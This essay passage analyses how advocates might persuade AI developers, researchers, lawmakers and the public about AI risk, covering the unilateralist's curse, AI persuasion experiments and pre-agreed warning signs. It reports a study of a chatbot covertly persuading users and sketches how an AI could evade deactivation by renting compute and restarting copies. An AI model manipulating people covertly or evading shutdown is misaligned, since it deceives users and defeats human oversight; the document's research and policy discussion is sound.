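Suppose that any one of ten developers could cause a catastrophe by going ahead with a dangerous system. An advocate who has a 90% chance of persuading each of them, independently of the others, has only a 35% chance of persuading all ten. The odds are far better if a majority decision binds all ten, because the advocate then needs to persuade only six.

| Chance of persuading each developer | Chance of persuading all ten | Chance of persuading at least six |
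|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 63% |
| 90% | 35% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

An advocate with a 60% chance of persuading each developer therefore gains more from a rule that binds the minority than from raising that chance to 90%.

The figures for all ten assume that the developers decide independently, but they read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their opinions probably move together. If they always agreed, the 35% would rise to 90%. The calculation also assumes that one unpersuaded developer is as dangerous as ten. If each adds a similar small amount of risk, persuading nine removes most of it. Persuading the leading companies might at least gain time.

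Bostrom and colleagues call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if everyone wants what is best for the world and no one is biased. Each member of a group estimates the value of a project and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the project is actually harmful, and p is the chance that one member mistakenly thinks it is good, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is

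P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single member has a 16% chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one member does is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten. The group's average opinion may be sensible, but the most optimistic member decides. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin thought that a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants became the country's most hated pests.

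The curse is a particular problem for an advocate who persuades people one at a time. If the whole group's estimates fell by one standard deviation, the probability that at least one of ten members goes ahead would drop from 82% to 21%. But persuading nine members would make no difference if the most optimistic one still thought the project was good. The most optimistic developer is also likely to be among the hardest to persuade.

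If a plan needs everyone's cooperation, the person who thinks worst of it can also block it, just as one permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. A voluntary pause in AI development could fail if a single company overestimated its downsides.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group ask what they should conclude if they are the only one in favor. In their example, the possible values of the project and the errors in members' estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. In a group of two, a member should then go ahead only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it is above 1. A developer could follow this rule without adopting the critics' view of the risk. But the rule is for people who want only the common good, and AI developers also stand to make money by going ahead.

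### Why a few people might be enough

Persuading the 2,778 researchers may matter less than persuading the few people who make the most important decisions. If ten people make most of those decisions, an advocate could spend 100 hours with each of them in half a working year. Holden Karnofsky's change of mind made AI risk a priority for a large funder, which later paid for some of the research on this disagreement. Persuading lawmakers could also have a wide effect, because a law can bind every developer in a country, including those who think it is unnecessary. ControlAI briefs lawmakers in the hope of achieving this.

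But the few people with power may be harder to persuade than ordinary researchers. They have more money and reputation at stake, and an advocate may never get 100 hours with them. A chief executive who decides to hold back also has to convince a board and investors, who can look for a replacement. A law applies only where a government has authority, so competing countries can end up in the same position as the ten developers.

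A respected convert can influence many others. Bristow and colleagues use the term "surprising validators" for people who help one camp understand another because their support is unexpected. There are more such people when opinions on different questions don't all divide along the same lines. A warning from Yann LeCun would be stronger evidence than another one from Roman Yampolskiy because it would be more surprising. This advantage fades after a famous convert's first warning, because later ones are less surprising.

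Public arguments also reach bystanders. Soares found that bystanders sometimes change their minds when the intended opponent doesn't, and some of them may be the next generation's decision makers.

### How views spread among researchers

The effect of persuading one researcher depends on how many others that researcher then persuades. If each persuaded researcher persuades half a person on average, every direct success eventually produces two persuaded people in total, because 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2. If the average is 0.9, the total is ten. If it is above one, the view keeps spreading until no one is left who will listen.

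There is little direct evidence of what this number is for AI risk. Nick Bostrom named instrumental convergence in 2012, yet most of the AI experts in Field's small survey knew at most its name. This suggests that the arguments had not spread far by themselves in more than a decade. The mean risk estimate in the AI Impacts surveys also rose only slightly between 2023 and 2024, and news or changes in who answered could explain that rise.

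Other people's opinions moved two of the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration, but only slightly. ControlAI's campaign gained momentum as politicians saw their colleagues sign, but signing meant taking a public position, which may have spread faster than the belief behind it.

Coworkers may be more persuasive than outside advocates. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, but the researchers note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. If that also holds for AI risk, a worried researcher may do more good by staying in a skeptical laboratory and talking to coworkers than by joining a group that already agrees. Leaving would end that influence and make room for a less worried replacement.

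### Speaking to everyone at once

Mass communication is an obvious alternative to thousands of separate conversations. Soares and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, spent most of its history on technical research, but in 2024 it made public communication and policy its top priorities. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Soares's talk at Harvard are part of this effort.

A book or advertisement can reach far more people than a conversation, but it usually moves each of them much less. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a video of a teacher raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of such an effect would remain outside a survey, when viewers haven't agreed to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. A month of YouTube advertisements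 could reach 42 million people and, at the lowest estimate, win over one in 2,000 of them, or 21,000 people.

People may be easier to persuade about AI risk than they were in the elections where Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact had almost no effect, because fewer people have firm opinions about AI risk. But a campaign can also divide people into opposing camps, which makes later persuasion harder. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. According to Bristow and colleagues, it also angered researchers who work on the harms AI already causes, because they thought it drew attention to speculative ones. Some of these critics might have welcomed tighter control of the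 same companies. Bristow and colleagues warn that splitting into camps, as people did over climate change and COVID-19, makes it harder to respond to a problem together.

Mass communication can affect the outcome without changing experts' minds. Some concerned participants in 2023 became less worried because society seemed more likely to act. In their view, public concern can reduce the danger even if LeCun and Yampolskiy never agree on how large it was.

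### Leaving the persuasion to AI

AI can persuade people without taking up a human speaker's time. A conversation with Chen and colleagues' chatbot used about five cents' worth of computing. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved people's political views 4.6 percentage points further than champion debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Its advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

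But the 86,000 hours calculated earlier were the listeners' hours, and AI can't do the listening for them. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) give some reason for optimism, because participants usually kept talking well past the two turns they needed for their pay. But AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* leaves open how far people would choose to have such conversations outside a paid survey.

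Chen and colleagues tested this with an advertisement that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages. If the chatbot permanently changed the minds of 5% of those 73, it would persuade about one in 2,300 of the people who saw the advertisement. That is close to the one in 2,000 assumed for the video, which needed no conversation.

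Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots would cost between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary advertising. This comparison favors the chatbots because it assumes they keep their full effect outside the survey while the video keeps only 1%. If the video kept 14%, the median expert's figure, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

Slipping arguments into conversations about other things seems to achieve very little, though it would let an AI reach people without having to find willing listeners. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36,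 about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Hidden persuasion would also be a strange way to warn people about deceptive AI. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The open conversation was more honest and more effective, but someone had to agree to it.

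People tend to dislike being approached by an AI with an agenda. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons reacted to a description of a political campaign that wanted to contact them about an issue they cared about. The campaign would use either a human or a chatbot, and it would try either to inform them or to change their minds. In both countries, people found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom. They also expected less good to come of it, thought worse of the organization behind it and were more inclined to avoid future campaigns. But the study did not find that they were consistently less willing to take part. So an AI may get as many conversations as a human campaigner while damaging the reputation of whoever sent it. People also reacted worse to open attempts at persuasion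 than to offers of information, even when the campaigner was human. However, participants judged only a description, and a useful conversation might have changed their opinion.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that AI persuades people in the real world on a scale similar to that seen in experiments. This is only moderate evidence that such persuasion isn't happening, because successful covert campaigns would be hard to see. But it is consistent with how hard it is to get people to start a conversation, and the effects in the 2026 experiments had mostly faded by the follow-up some months later.

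Using AI to persuade people would cause a further problem in this dispute. Participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims. The correlation between a persuader's share of false claims and participants' sense that it had made things up was only 0.05. Either camp could use AI persuaders, and the companies that build them could decide which positions they will argue for. Those companies have a direct interest in what people conclude about AI risk.

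### Acting together without agreeing

People can support the same policy for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties settle what to do and leave the deeper question open. ControlAI's signatures are poor evidence that politicians believe AI could cause extinction, but passing a law takes votes, which count regardless of why politicians cast them.

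The skeptics and the concerned participants were closer on AI's long-term risks than on its risks by 2100. Their median estimates for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were 30% and 40%, respectively. The concerned group's median odds on that question were about 1.6 times the skeptics', compared with 208 times for existential catastrophe by 2100.

That agreement is a good basis for long-term research but a weaker one for emergency measures. A skeptic who thinks the danger is several centuries away can reasonably believe there is plenty of time to prepare. The question also covered very different harms, from extinction to very low well-being, so the two groups may not have been thinking of the same future.

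Several skeptics also thought small risks called for action now. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die.

Whether the two sides can agree on a policy depends on its break-even point, the credence above which it is worth the cost:

break-even credence = cost of the policy ÷ (loss in a catastrophe × share of the risk the policy removes)

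Suppose independent safety audits cost a hundred-thousandth of what a catastrophe would destroy and remove a tenth of the risk. They are worth having for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 0.01%, which includes both the median skeptic (0.12%) and the median concerned participant (20%). A long halt that costs a hundredth of the loss and removes half the risk is worth it only above 2%, so the two would disagree about it. The costs and risk reductions here are invented, and people who give great weight to future generations will count the loss as larger. But the example shows why the same disagreement about risk can matter a great deal for one policy and not at all for another.

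Bristow and colleagues find similar common ground between researchers who focus on present harms and those who focus on controlling future AI. Both groups want strong regulation and assessments of a system's likely impact, and they support many of the same proposals. They also think that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously enough, and that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo later.

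Two of the best-known opposing camps have tried to write down such an agreement. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and soon far surpassing people. Later that year, its writers joined Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, in a statement of their shared views. They agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue its makers' goals, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be more open about what they build. They also wanted governments to watch for any company secretly using AI to speed up its own research. Neither side had to give up its forecast, but they still disagree about the most expensive measures.

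### Agreeing in advance on warning signs

For the more burdensome measures, the two sides can agree to act only if a particular warning sign appears. In 2023, the median skeptic saw a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant a 25% chance, that testers would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. This disagreement makes it easier for both to accept a halt in that case, because the skeptic thinks it will almost certainly not be triggered, while the concerned participant can see a substantial chance that it will.

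In 2024, Karnofsky sketched possible "tripwire" abilities for such agreements. The same year, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a system if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise was voluntary and each company chose its own thresholds, so the problem of the most optimistic developer remained largely unsolved.

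Agreeing beforehand also makes it harder for either side to explain the result away, but only if the wording is exact. For example, "avoid deactivation" could mean that an AI can rent computers from several companies and restart whenever someone shuts down a copy, or that it can break into secure computing centers, which would be much harder.

A skeptic may also object when the sign appears. In 2023 the median skeptic would have raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe only to 1% after such a finding, below the 2% at which the halt in the example breaks even. The skeptic would have to keep a promise that no longer seemed worthwhile, so the agreement would need a way to enforce it. People who think AI could become uncontrollable without any clear warning gain little from waiting for one, so they will want some measures to start sooner.
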